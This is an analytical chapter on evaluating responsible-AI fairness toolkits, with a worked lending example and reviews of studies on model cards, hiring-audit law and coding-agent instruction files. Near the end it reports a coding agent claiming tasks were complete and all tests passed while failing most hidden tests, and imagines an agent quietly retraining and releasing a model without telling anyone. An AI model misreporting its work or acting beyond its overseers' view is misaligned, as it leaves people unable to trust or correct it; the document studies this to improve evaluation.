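An evaluation that starts from a tool's goal also starts from its makers' idea of ethics. Richmond Wong and colleagues give reasons to distrust that idea in *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022). They studied 27 toolkits, chosen from 57 found in 2021, and concluded that most presented ethics as technical work for individual technical staff. The makers of one toolkit, for example, wrote that its bias report would rate a model as fair if all the fairness metrics were fair. Some toolkit makers described fairness as both a social and a technical problem and urged developers to consult affected people, but they offered little guidance on how to do so. Only one toolkit included resources to help employees organise at work.

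Hollanek (2024), in *The Ethico-Politics of Design Toolkits*, argues that most toolkits rest on a reductionist conception of ethics, which limits the change they can bring about. Hollanek contrasts them with alternatives whose creators draw on feminist theory and critical design and reject the idea that ethics can be a box-ticking exercise for engineers.

An evaluator who judges a toolkit only by its own standard can miss serious problems. Suppose the gap in wrongful rejections falls below the limit in all 40 of the lender's models. The toolkit has fully met its standard, yet the additional loans may carry ruinous interest rates and rejected applicants may have no way to appeal. A favourable evaluation could even do harm by giving the lender evidence that it has dealt with fairness. Wong and colleagues warn that practitioners may stop seeing a problem as a legitimate ethical issue if it falls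 outside their toolkits.

Wong and colleagues object that many toolkit makers expect reflection or discussion to lead to change without explaining how. The evaluator can answer part of this criticism by writing out the chain as if-then statements, which make missing explanations easier to see. For example, the makers of Deon, which generates ethics checklists, wanted to remind the developers "that have influence over how data science gets done". The chain would state as a condition that developers have this influence, and the evaluator could check it by finding out who can delay a release.

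It is better to judge the tool by standards that its makers did not choose. The UN guide separates performance indicators, which compare a programme's results with its plan, from compliance indicators, which begin with human rights standards whatever the programme's aims. The lender's evaluator could use both kinds. They could ask applicants what fair treatment would mean to them, then measure, for instance, the interest rates on the additional loans or the proportion of rejected applicants who receive a reason they can contest. If the toolkit narrows the gap but changes nothing else that applicants care about, the evaluator should report both findings.

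This answers only part of the objection. Broader measures can show that a toolkit achieves too little, but not what a new law, or a decision not to automate lending, would have achieved instead. Even so, narrow goals are worth testing, because a toolkit that cannot reduce a gap in error rates is unlikely to achieve anything more ambitious. Wong and colleagues say they do not want the field to abandon toolkits, and they recommend that designers add support for non-technical work, for consulting people from other backgrounds and for collective action. Each recommendation would add conditions to the chain that an evaluator could also test.

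### Whether the chain is too linear

The complaint that Donabedian's model is too linear covers two problems. First, AI development contains loops, in which outcomes alter structure and process. Second, processes and outcomes don't match one to one. OHCHR acknowledged in its 2008 report that several processes often contribute to the same outcome, and that one process may affect several outcomes.

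An evaluator can deal with loops by going through the chain repeatedly. Donabedian's later work on quality assurance suggests a similar approach, which Alba and Straetemans summarise in nine steps, from deciding what to monitor to changing people's behaviour through readjustment and education. The lender's teams each release a model about every ten weeks, so the evaluator can treat each release as one pass through the chain. If complaints about a team's second release persuade managers to let someone delay the third, the evaluator records a change in structure between the two. Every cause then comes before its effect, even though outcomes also affect structure. The toolkit's makers may update the software during the study, so the evaluator should record which version each team used.

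A tool that has several effects needs more than one chain. The lender's toolkit, for example, might narrow the gap in wrongful rejections but also take up time a team used to spend on privacy checks. Berman and colleagues borrow an idea from education research, where some writers classify learning outcomes as predicted or unpredicted and as desirable or undesirable. Under this approach, the makers of a responsible AI tool would say in advance which practices they expect it to improve, and evaluators would look for all four kinds of change. It would be sensible to write at least one chain that ends in harm, because an evaluator who expects only benefits may not collect the data that would reveal anything else.

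The objection still has some force because the parts of the chain change at different speeds. The UN guide describes outcome indicators as slow-moving, since they combine the effects of many processes over time. If the lender's evaluator measures borrowers' debts two years after a loan, the team will have released ten more versions of its model, and some borrowers will have applied again under a later version. The evaluator can track how process and the built system affect each other from one release to the next, but any claim about outcomes must cover the whole period in which the lender used the toolkit.

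## Measuring structure: what the organisation puts in place

An evaluator can measure the structure part of the lender's chain first, because its conditions exist before any team uses the toolkit on a release. The table lists six proposed indicators derived from the chain. No trial has linked them to fairer models.

| Indicator | What a policy document might show | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
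| Protected staff time | Hours set aside for fairness work on each release | Compare the policy with timesheets, especially from the weeks before a deadline |
| Authority to delay a release | The name of the person who has it | Look for releases that the person delayed, and for managers who overruled them |
| Incentives | Fairness among the criteria for bonuses | Compare the bonuses of teams that released late to fix a gap with those of teams that released on time |
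| Training | Certificates of completion | Give developers a sample report with a gap above the limit and ask what they would do |
| Access to demographic data | Permission to use the data for testing | Ask a developer to retrieve the data, then record how long it takes and how many applicants have no group recorded |
| Place in the release pipeline | A diagram with the toolkit as a required step | Submit a test model with a known gap and see whether it gets through |

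Authority is particularly easy to overstate in a policy document. If the person named as able to stop a release has never delayed one, they may have had no reason to, or they may have learned that trying would be unwise. To help tell which, an evaluator can ask several team members separately who could stop the next release. If they give different names, or none, the named person probably lacks that authority in practice.

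Senior managers would have to agree to the test in the last row, but the team should not know which model is the test, because they may then treat it with unusual care. The test should also show whether a developer in a hurry can skip the step.

### Why structure is cheap to measure and weak as evidence

Structural evidence takes little work to collect because much of it already exists in documents and changes slowly. The lender sets its bonus rules once for all 40 teams, so the evaluator needs to read them only once, whereas process varies from release to release. The checks in the table take more work than reading policies, but much less than following 200 releases.

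Structure provides weak evidence because it is the part of the chain furthest from the result. Donabedian found no sign that accreditation was in itself related to the quality of care in New York City's hospitals. Several studies in his 1966 review did link doctors' training and qualifications to the care they gave, although the relationship depended on the type of training, its length and the hospital that provided it. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a plausible indicator matters.

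A structural score that is right on average can also be wrong about a particular group. The researcher Makover rated medical groups in a New York health plan on both their structure and their care. Groups that followed the plan's minimum standards more closely generally gave better care, but the exceptions were so marked that Makover questioned whether one of the two rating methods was reliable. The lender could reasonably use structural scores to compare its better-supported teams with the rest, but not to certify that any one team builds fair models.

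Donabedian also suggested that differences between doctors might disappear in the best and worst hospitals and show only in average ones. If the same is true of development teams, a toolkit may change little in a team that has no time to use it or in one that would have caught the problem anyway. The evaluator should keep the indicators separate for each team, because a single total for the lender would hide this pattern.

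Missing structure is stronger evidence than existing structure. A team cannot run a disaggregated evaluation without demographic data, but it may have the data and never look at it.

### How current instruments score structure

The most detailed scores for AI companies concern catastrophic risk rather than fairness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the policies in which 12 companies describe how they will identify and limit such risks from their most advanced models. It uses 65 criteria in four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One criterion is whether the company defines the maximum risk it will accept in each area. A policy scores from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, depending on how fully it covers the point, and scores lower for vague wording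 such as "may consider".

| Company | Overall score | Risk governance | Lowest of the four dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% |
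| Naver | 10% | 18% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% |

The median overall score was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best policy on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so the companies could improve a good deal by adopting one another's policies. Governance, the dimension closest to the lender's indicators, had the largest gap between the median (20 per cent) and the best available practice (75 per cent). Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in any detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the policies often did not make clear who could veto a decision.

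These scores are for written policies, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with careful staff and a thin policy would score badly, and that one with a detailed policy might not follow it. xAI, for instance, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Companies also earn credit for a commitment regardless of its quality, even if they set a danger threshold that is too high to catch anything. The scores for G42 and Anthropic need extra caution because the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped to write the policy of G42, which came third, and Anthropic replaced the assessed policy in February 2026.

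The ranking also depends on what the assessors count. Meta scored one point more than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which assesses a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) defines five levels of readiness for governing AI in hospitals, based on a review of 29 articles (the abstract gives 35). The levels cover seven domains, from organisational structure to monitoring, and a hospital finds its level by marking each requirement as present or absent. Level 3 requires a named governance body with the right to make decisions, documented validation that includes checks on subgroups of patients, and live monitoring with a way to report incidents. The weakest domain sets the overall level, so a hospital without monitoring stays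 at Level 2 however advanced its other work is.

The weakest-link rule can change a ranking. If Stelling and colleagues had ranked companies by their weakest dimension instead of their average, OpenAI would have come ahead of Anthropic, and Microsoft would have fallen from joint sixth to joint ninth. The rule suits conditions that a tool cannot work without. A lender's team with five of the six indicators but no demographic data would average 83 per cent and still be unable to run the evaluation. However, the rule gives a team with one gap the same score as a team with six, and some indicators, such as incentives, probably help without being essential. It is better to report all six results and say in advance which ones the tool needs.

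Organisations also have an obvious reason to rate themselves generously on the hospital model. Its higher levels demand resources that small organisations lack, such as an executive in charge of AI at Level 4 and world-class research capabilities at Level 5. Hussein and colleagues intend the levels as targets for organisations of different sizes, so a small clinic that uses one approved product with great care may properly sit near the bottom. A level is therefore a poor measure of diligence, and it does not show whether the governance body has ever rejected a product or whether patients are safer as a result.

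### A simulated test of who can act

A framework may fail because the people who use it cannot act on what they find. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, examined this possibility for the AI Risk Management Framework, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They simulated staff at a consumer lender by asking the language model GPT-5.5 to answer as a senior executive, an executive running a business line, a middle manager or the owner of the AI system. Each role responded to three problems with each of two systems, a conventional model that scores loan risk and a language-model assistant for the staff who decide on loans. The problems were a poorly justified rejection, an apparent disparity affecting a protected group, and staff who relied too heavily on the system. The researchers collected five answers for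 each combination of role, system and problem, 120 in total.

A language model then scored the answers. It gave all 120 full marks for understanding the role and turning the framework into suitable local work. It rated only 57 as producing governance value, which means helping the organisation see a problem, decide about it or correct it, and only 22 as plausibly reducing risk. All 30 answers from the senior executive produced governance value, compared with 18 from the business-line executive, 6 from the middle manager and 3 from the system owner. Simons and Broniatowski attribute this difference to authority rather than better reasoning. The people closest to the system may notice a problem first, but they often cannot pause the system or pay for a correction.

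Answers about the scoring model and the assistant had governance value at similar rates (27 of 60 and 30 of 60), but more answers about the scoring model qualified as reducing risk (17, compared with 5 for the assistant). The scoring model had familiar things to adjust, such as thresholds. Much of the assistant's risk came from how staff relied on it, and none of the 20 answers about over-reliance on it qualified as reducing risk.

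The method supports a much weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests. The simulated employees had the powers that a language model assigned to them, and they faced no real managers or deadlines. The scoring also builds in part of the result, because an answer could rate well on carrying guidance through the organisation only if it connected that guidance to somebody with the authority to act. The counts for this rating matched those for governance value in every role, and Simons and Broniatowski warn against treating the two as separate findings. The differences between roles are far too large to be chance, but this means only that the same prompts would probably produce them again. The researchers limit their statistical claims to the scored answers and name tests with human teams as a next step.

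The study is more useful as a source of hypotheses. The lender's evaluator could trace a few real findings from the developer who made them to the person who could act on them, then check whether the developer received a decision. If findings regularly stop at middle management, more training for developers is unlikely to help.

### Local Law 144

New York City has tried to create structure by law. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The law does not require the tool to pass the audit. The disclosures are meant to let applicants avoid biased tools, and to push employers towards fairer ones through publicity and the risk of discrimination cases.

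The audits report each group's impact ratio, which is the share of its applicants that the tool selects divided by the highest share for any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for employers' audit reports and notices for applicants as job applicants would, about four months after the law took effect. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 with an audit report, 13 with a notice, and 11 with both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, they found 14 with an audit report and 12 with a notice.

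It would be easy to conclude that about 95 per cent of the employers broke the law. But Wright and colleagues give seven reasons why an employer might have nothing to show:

- It does not use an automated tool.
- It uses one but does not know about the law.
- It has decided that the law does not cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one.
- It has an audit but keeps the results private to limit its legal risk.
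- It sends its notices to applicants by email or post.
- It has put the documents where few people would find them.

They call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell a breach from a case in which the law does not apply. The rate of compliance with the duty to publish depends on how many employers the law covers, which is unknown. The rate would be 45 per cent if the law covered 40 of the 391 employers, including all 18 with audits, but only 6 per cent if it covered 300.

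Employers have wide discretion over whether they are covered. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different obligations. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used such tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York City because of the law. That employer would look the same in the counts as one that ignored the law.

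The search's sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so we can learn little from it about other parts of the job market. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notices that employers send afterwards. But a determined applicant would have had much the same trouble as the students, who clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average.

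The published audits are probably not typical either. Only 9 of their 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Clients have a financial incentive to withhold unfavourable results. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation, while an unfavourable audit could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case.

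More audits appeared later. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for over a year and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by early November 2024. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. Many audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, which can alter the result. If the example above had another 50 applicants who did not state their sex, 10 of whom advanced, and all 50 were women, then 50 of 150 women would have advanced and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

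The state comptroller then examined enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025. The comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, so a small number of complaints did not show that employers were complying. The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, whereas the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The difference arose partly because the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

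The lender could make similar mistakes. If its teams decide for themselves which models need the toolkit, the evaluator will not know how many should have used it, so the list of models should come from the release system. City & State (2026) reported that another state review found the same problem in New York's city government, criticising it for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson pointed to a record number of tools in the latest annual list, but a longer list could mean more tools or better reporting. The evaluator should also have two people independently assess a sample of the structural evidence, since the gap between 1 problem and 17 came from different readings of the same audits.

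The city's enforcement has changed since the comptroller's audit. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's alert, reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division. The department had also agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations. The counts from 2023 and 2024 therefore come from a period of weak enforcement and cannot show how employers would respond to the same law under an active regulator.

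## Measuring process: whether developers work differently

Once the lender has installed its fairness toolkit and given its teams time to use it, the evaluator can examine what the teams do with it. A claim that developers "use" the toolkit could mean that somebody opened it, that the team used it as intended, that it revealed a problem, or that the team changed a decision because of it. Opening the toolkit is the easiest of these to measure and the least informative.

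### Four process measures

The table defines each measure for the lender, with invented results for one year's 200 releases.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | Releases for which a team member opened the toolkit's report beforehand | All releases | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Used as intended | Releases for which the team measured wrongful rejections among recent applicants, separately for each group, before deciding to release | Releases for which a team member opened the report | 120 of 160 (75%) |
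| Revealed a problem | Releases for which the evaluation found a gap above the lender's limit | Releases for which the team used the toolkit as intended | 30 of 120 (25%) |
| Changed a decision | Releases that the team had planned to make but retrained, delayed or withdrew because of the gap | Releases for which the toolkit revealed a problem | 12 of 30 (40%) |

Multiplying the four rates gives the share of all releases for which the toolkit changed a decision:

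0.80 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.06

The lender could truthfully report 80, 40 or 6 per cent, so the evaluator should publish the denominators as well, especially if managers turn one of these rates into a target. The 6 per cent figure does not mean the toolkit failed, because many of the models may have had no gap to correct.

A change in the number of problems revealed is hard to interpret. If the number falls from 30 to 10 the following year, the models may have improved, or the teams may have started testing them on easier data. The evaluator can find out which by repeating the evaluation on a random sample of releases. If 15 of 50 sampled models had a gap above the limit, about 60 of the 200 releases would have one. The 30 that the toolkit revealed would be half of them. The rest are probably among the 80 releases whose teams did not use the toolkit as intended.

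To tell whether a decision changed, the evaluator needs to know what the team would otherwise have done. Each team could record its plan (release, retrain or delay) before opening the report. If a team planned to release the model and then retrains it, the evaluator counts a change. If it had already scheduled the retraining, the evaluator doesn't attribute it to the toolkit. The ideal rate of changed decisions may be below 100 per cent. When a gap is based on only a dozen applicants, for example, the team may be right to release the model and watch the next few months' figures.

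### Logs, documents, observation and interviews

Logs are the easiest evidence to collect, and they can cover all 200 releases. They can show when somebody opened a report and which data the team tested, but not whether anybody understood the results. They are therefore partial evidence that the team used the tool as intended and poor evidence of why a decision changed.

Documents such as Model Cards and datasheets (standard forms that describe a dataset) may give the reasons. But Donabedian asks whether an evaluator who relies on records is rating the record or the care. He cites a study of general practice that found poor records were compatible with good or even excellent care. AI documentation also has the opposite problem, because software can fill in a form even when nobody has done the thinking the form is supposed to prompt.

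Some evidence of this comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards posted there by October 2022. Of these, 74.3 per cent had a section on training, but only 17.4 per cent had one on limitations and 15.4 per cent had one on evaluation. Only 639 cards, or 2.0 per cent, had a section on environmental impact, and 542 of those sections appeared to come from a model-building tool, as their wording matched its template. Liang and colleagues welcome this automation because it makes developers more aware of emissions, but a section written by software is not evidence that any developer considered them.

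The evaluation sections are weak evidence of testing too. By the researchers' analysis, only 26.9 per cent of them discussed results, which is about 4 per cent of all the cards (0.154 × 0.269 = 0.041). Those results tended to be averages for a whole dataset rather than figures for each group. An evaluator cannot conclude that the other developers did no testing, since some may not have written it up. The sample also includes anyone who shared a model, so it is a poor guide to companies with formal release procedures.

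Liang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads rose by 29.0 per cent for the 16 models in the second batch, but there was no clear effect for the 26 in the first, possibly because of the Thanksgiving holiday. Downloads measure what a model's users do. Because the models' own developers did not write the cards, the experiment could not show whether writing a card changes how a developer works.

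The medical studies in Donabedian's review suggest ways to tell poor records from poor work. Rosenfeld separated faults that poor record-keeping could explain from those it could not, and the same distinction applies easily to a Model Card. An empty field for error rates by group may be an oversight in the paperwork. If the card is complete but the log shows that the tests were run two weeks after the release, the fault is in the work. Lembcke had experts re-examine the original slides and films instead of trusting the reports on them, and the lender's evaluator can likewise rerun an evaluation from the saved model and data. Some researchers studied surgical patients partly because the evidence about them did not all come from the surgeon's own notes. Saved models, code changes and release dates similarly give the evaluator evidence beyond the developers' own write-ups.

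An experienced colleague could also sit in on release meetings and note whether anyone raises the toolkit's results. As in medicine, though, people may behave differently when watched. Donabedian listed the usual reassurances: doctors often do not know the study's real purpose, they soon get used to the observer, they cannot change settled habits, and any change would make care look better than it is. He was not persuaded, and called measuring this effect "an unsolved problem".

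These reassurances are even weaker for the lender. The toolkit is new, so the team will probably guess why the observer has come, and its habits are what the evaluator expects to change. An overestimate is also the most damaging error, because it could make a useless toolkit look effective. The evaluator can partly address this by comparing each team's logs from observed and unobserved weeks. If teams open the report for 95 per cent of releases in the observed weeks and 70 per cent in the others, the evaluator should not treat what happened in the meetings as normal practice.

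Interviews can supply reasons that nobody wrote down. In one study of Michigan hospitals, talking to the attending doctors changed the assessment of 12.6 per cent of cases. Donabedian notes that researchers in another study discarded what doctors told them unless the course of treatment or other concrete evidence supported it. The lender's evaluator could adopt that rule and count a changed decision only if a message, code change or release record confirms it.

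It is better to interview developers about one named release, within a few days of it, than about their general approach to fairness. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) first ran pilot interviews with six software engineering researchers and concluded that people might not remember the ethical decisions they had made at work, or might be uncomfortable discussing them face to face.

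### Experiments with developers

After those pilots, McNamara and colleagues tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) with an online questionnaire. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. A randomly chosen group learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, read a short version and received a link to the full text. The control group learned only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose what to do in 11 situations.

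The researchers found no significant difference in any of the 11 situations, among either students or professionals. In one situation, participants had to decide whether to copy work data to a personal drive so they could continue at home. Five of the 49 professionals with the code chose to copy it, compared with 6 of the 56 without.

The study also shows why opening a tool is weak evidence that developers work differently. The researchers logged students' activity on the web page and repeated the analysis without those who had neither opened the full code nor spent 30 seconds on the page. This removed only two people from the group given the code, and there was still no significant difference. Nearly all the students given the code had met this basic standard for opening it, but it had no detectable effect on their decisions.

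However, the groups were so small that the study could have missed a modest effect. The control group had also received a reminder about ethics, and the choices were hypothetical. The result is good evidence that showing people a code once does not have a large effect, but it is weak evidence about a code that a company discusses and enforces.

*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) reports more encouraging results with datasheets, from a study also published as a paper in 2021. Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to plan a face-recognition system that a chain of jewellery stores would use to spot repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. All of them received 171 photographs, mostly of men and nearly all of white people. Boyd randomly assigned 11 engineers to receive a datasheet as well. The engineers thought aloud for about 25 minutes, then answered questions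 that led up to a direct one about ethics.

Ten of the 11 engineers given a datasheet read at least part of it, although nobody had told them to. Seven of the 11 raised an ethical issue before the questions began, compared with 4 of the 12 without a datasheet. The difference is promising, but if the datasheet had no effect, chance would still produce one at least this large in its favour about 15 per cent of the time.

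The recordings give some idea of how a datasheet might work. One engineer read the whole datasheet in order and jokingly dismissed much of it as irrelevant to the task, but then learned that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs. "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," the engineer said. But this datasheet was unusually helpful, because it stated that the data came from a mostly white and male source and that the people pictured might not have consented. A datasheet that disclosed less would probably have prompted fewer concerns.

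Asking engineers directly about ethics also worked well. All 12 engineers without a datasheet had raised an ethical issue by the end of the interview, five of them only when Boyd asked about ethics. Boyd suggests that organisations could ask developers about ethical problems from time to time rather than on a regular form, where developers might eventually answer "no" out of habit.

The evidence on decisions is much thinner, because the engineers made too few unprompted judgments for Boyd to compare the groups. Four engineers proposed replacing the dataset, and all four had the datasheet. But noticing a problem did not always lead to a sensible response. One engineer without a datasheet looked for a way to darken the skin of people in the existing photographs.

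Interviews about fairness toolkits show that people can often use a tool without using it as intended. Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *☑ Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, asked 30 practitioners how they would build a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Twenty already knew Fairlearn or AIF360, a similar toolkit from IBM. The other ten did this first task, took a tutorial on one of the toolkits, and then did a second task about demand for medical services.

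After the tutorial, the newcomers began to discuss unfair predictions and to weigh fairness metrics against accuracy, which had not come naturally to them before. The researchers found no evidence that the toolkits made practitioners think more, or less, about wider harms, such as whether the model should exist at all. Many also used the toolkits uncritically, which a log that only counts users would not show. Six of the ten newcomers, four of the nine people with some experience and two of the eleven with a lot either applied every available metric without considering what it meant or accepted a model once some often arbitrary metric reached a certain value.

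The toolkit may not account for all of the newcomers' progress. No comparison group did the second task without a tutorial, and the interviewers asked questions about harm throughout. When asked whether the toolkit had changed their perspective, one participant replied, "I mean more after this discussion altogether." Donabedian had a similar worry about observation, and here the interview itself changed how people thought about the task.

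*Surfacing Differences in Practices When Building Fair Machine Learning Systems* (Noritsyna, 2022), a bachelor's thesis from the same research group, also drew on 30 interviews about the two toolkits. Practitioners' approaches seemed to vary less with toolkit experience than with training or a job in ethics and fairness. Those with toolkit experience knew that the researchers had recruited them for it, so they could often guess that the study was about fairness. Comparing experienced and inexperienced users could therefore exaggerate how much the experienced users had learned from the toolkit.

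These experiments measured what people noticed and said they would do. Other studies have inspected the models that participants built, which is evidence about the built system.

### AI agents as the tool's users

Where AI agents write and test much of the code, the direct user of a responsible AI tool may be an agent. Developers commonly instruct coding agents through a text file, often named AGENTS.md, kept with the project's code. The lender could use this file to tell its agents to run the fairness toolkit before every release and report any gap above the limit.

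A datasheet or checklist is meant to make a person stop and think, as it did for the engineer who became uncomfortable, but an agent can read the same document and run every test in it without anyone stopping to think. People may still reflect when they write the agent's instructions or review its work, but the evaluator has to check for that separately.

Logs of coding agents are much more detailed than logs of human developers. They can include the commands an agent ran, the files it changed and its messages to the developer, which makes it easier to check whether the agent tested the right groups on the right data. But how often the instruction file is opened becomes an almost meaningless measure, because many coding tools load the file automatically at the start of a session.

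A thorough-looking file is not evidence that the agent works differently either. *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (Zietsman, 2026) assessed 34 AGENTS.md files from public projects. Three AI models scored each file from 0 to 5, with up to one point each for defining success, giving criteria for judging the work, setting limits on the agent's task, distinguishing types of data and requiring a final check. Of the 102 scores, 38 (37 per cent) fell below 2.5, which the study treats as structurally incomplete.

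The scores are uncertain. The study's method sets the threshold for completeness at 3.0, but its results use 2.5. Claude scored half the files below 2.5, while Gemini scored only 15 per cent below it. The file with the highest average was Zietsman's own, although the models did not know who had written it. More importantly, Zietsman did not examine any agent's output. In Donabedian's terms, the instruction file is one of the rules under which development happens, so its quality is evidence of structure.

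An agent may not follow even a well-written file. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, examined 6,541 code changes that agents made in 268 projects. They picked out explicit instructions from the projects' files and wrote scripts to test whether the code changes complied with each one. Agents complied more often than not, but compliance split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and instructions they essentially never followed.

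The lender's evaluator should therefore report compliance for each instruction. If agents always obey six of ten instructions and never obey the other four, the average is 60 per cent, but the toolkit is never used if the instruction to run it is among the four. Voria and colleagues could test only instructions that leave visible traces in the code. A script can check whether an agent ran a particular test, but not whether it followed an instruction to consider who might be harmed. They also did not compare these agents with agents working without the file, so some of them might have done the same things anyway.

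In controlled tests, Gloaguen (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, found that agents followed the instructions in these files well, but that the files did not generally help them complete software tasks and raised the cost by more than 20 per cent on average. According to Voria and colleagues, the same research showed that agents used tools named in the file far more often than tools it did not name, so naming the fairness toolkit in the lender's file will probably make agents run it more often. In their own study, Voria and colleagues found more uneven compliance, possibly because they examined work on real projects rather than controlled tasks.

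Following an instruction can also make the work worse. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents small programming tasks with no instruction file, a one-page file of rules, or a neutral file of the same length, then checked the results with tests that the agents could not see. Three agents did about equally well with and without the rules. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex CLI, fell from 99.0 to 67.7 per cent because it followed a rule that conflicted with the tasks. In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules, it reported that the task was complete and all tests had passed. Its own tests had passed, but it had failed more than half of the hidden ones. Dhuri ran each combination only once, and the 11 steps came from four projects, so the rate could easily differ in another trial. But the case shows why an evaluator should not accept an agent's report of its own work, just as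 an evaluator of medical care should not accept a doctor's assurance that the care was optimal.

An evaluator can give an agent the same task repeatedly, with and without the tool, and without letting it remember earlier attempts. A developer who had already found the gap in a credit model could not approach it afresh. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), for example, tested two agents with project information provided in three different ways, and ran every task three times under each. The results may not apply to the next version of an agent, however, so the evaluator should use the logs to identify which version ran. In Dhuri's experiment, Codex CLI ran a different model from the one planned.

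For the lender, two of the four measures need tighter definitions when agents use the toolkit. A problem should count as revealed only if the agent's finding reaches a person who can act on it, and the record of a changed decision should state whether a person or an agent made it. Otherwise an agent could find a gap, retrain the model until the gap fell below the limit, and release it without telling anyone. The model might well be fairer, but nobody at the lender would learn of problems such as missing income data for many applicants in the disadvantaged group, and other teams would keep using the same data.

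## Measuring whether the built system changed

The lender's records show that the toolkit changed the decision about 12 of the year's 200 releases, but not whether applicants then faced a different model. A team that delays a release may eventually issue the model it had planned, and a team that retrains a model may end up with much the same errors.

The evaluator needs to compare each released model with the one the team would have released without the toolkit. The closest match is the version the team had ready before it opened the toolkit's report. If teams save this version, the evaluator can run both on the same recent applications, after checking that neither was trained on them. The previous release is easier to obtain but makes a poorer comparison, because it also lacks the other changes the team made over ten weeks.

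### What to inspect in a release

The evaluator can start with the model's features, the facts about an applicant that it uses, such as income or postcode. Removing sex from the features changes the system but may not change its decisions, because the remaining features may still indicate an applicant's sex. To check whether the model uses sex directly, the evaluator can submit pairs of applications that differ only in sex and compare the scores. Any model without that feature will pass, so this test cannot replace comparing error rates.

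Teams may also add data. The evaluator can count the records from each group and the records with missing values in each version's dataset. New records matter only if the team retrained the model on them.

The gap in wrongful rejections is the most direct measure, but the lender cannot observe it fully because it doesn't learn whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of applicants who fall just short, or buy credit records that show how rejected applicants handled loans from other lenders. Both estimates would be imperfect, because the first method covers only borderline cases and the second covers only people who found a loan elsewhere. The evaluator should at least use the same method for both versions.

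The threshold is the score an applicant needs for approval. A team can narrow or widen the gap by moving the threshold, without retraining anything, so the evaluator should test each version at the threshold the lender uses.

Finally, a team can limit what the model is used for. A Model Card might state that a model trained on salaried applicants should not assess self-employed ones. That statement alone, like the toolkit's fairness report, is evidence of process. If the software sends self-employed applicants to a loan officer instead, the built system has changed, and the evaluator can confirm this by submitting a test application.

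### Counting cancelled projects

The largest change a toolkit can make to a system is to lead the lender to cancel it, but a sample of released systems leaves out cancelled ones. Suppose the lender starts 20 projects to build new models, five of which have gaps above its limit. Without the toolkit, it releases all 20, so 25 per cent exceed the limit. With the toolkit, it cancels three of the five and releases the other 17 models unchanged, so 12 per cent (2 of 17) exceed the limit. An evaluator who compared only these percentages would conclude that developers had learned to build fairer models, while one who looked only for changes to released models would conclude that the toolkit had no effect.

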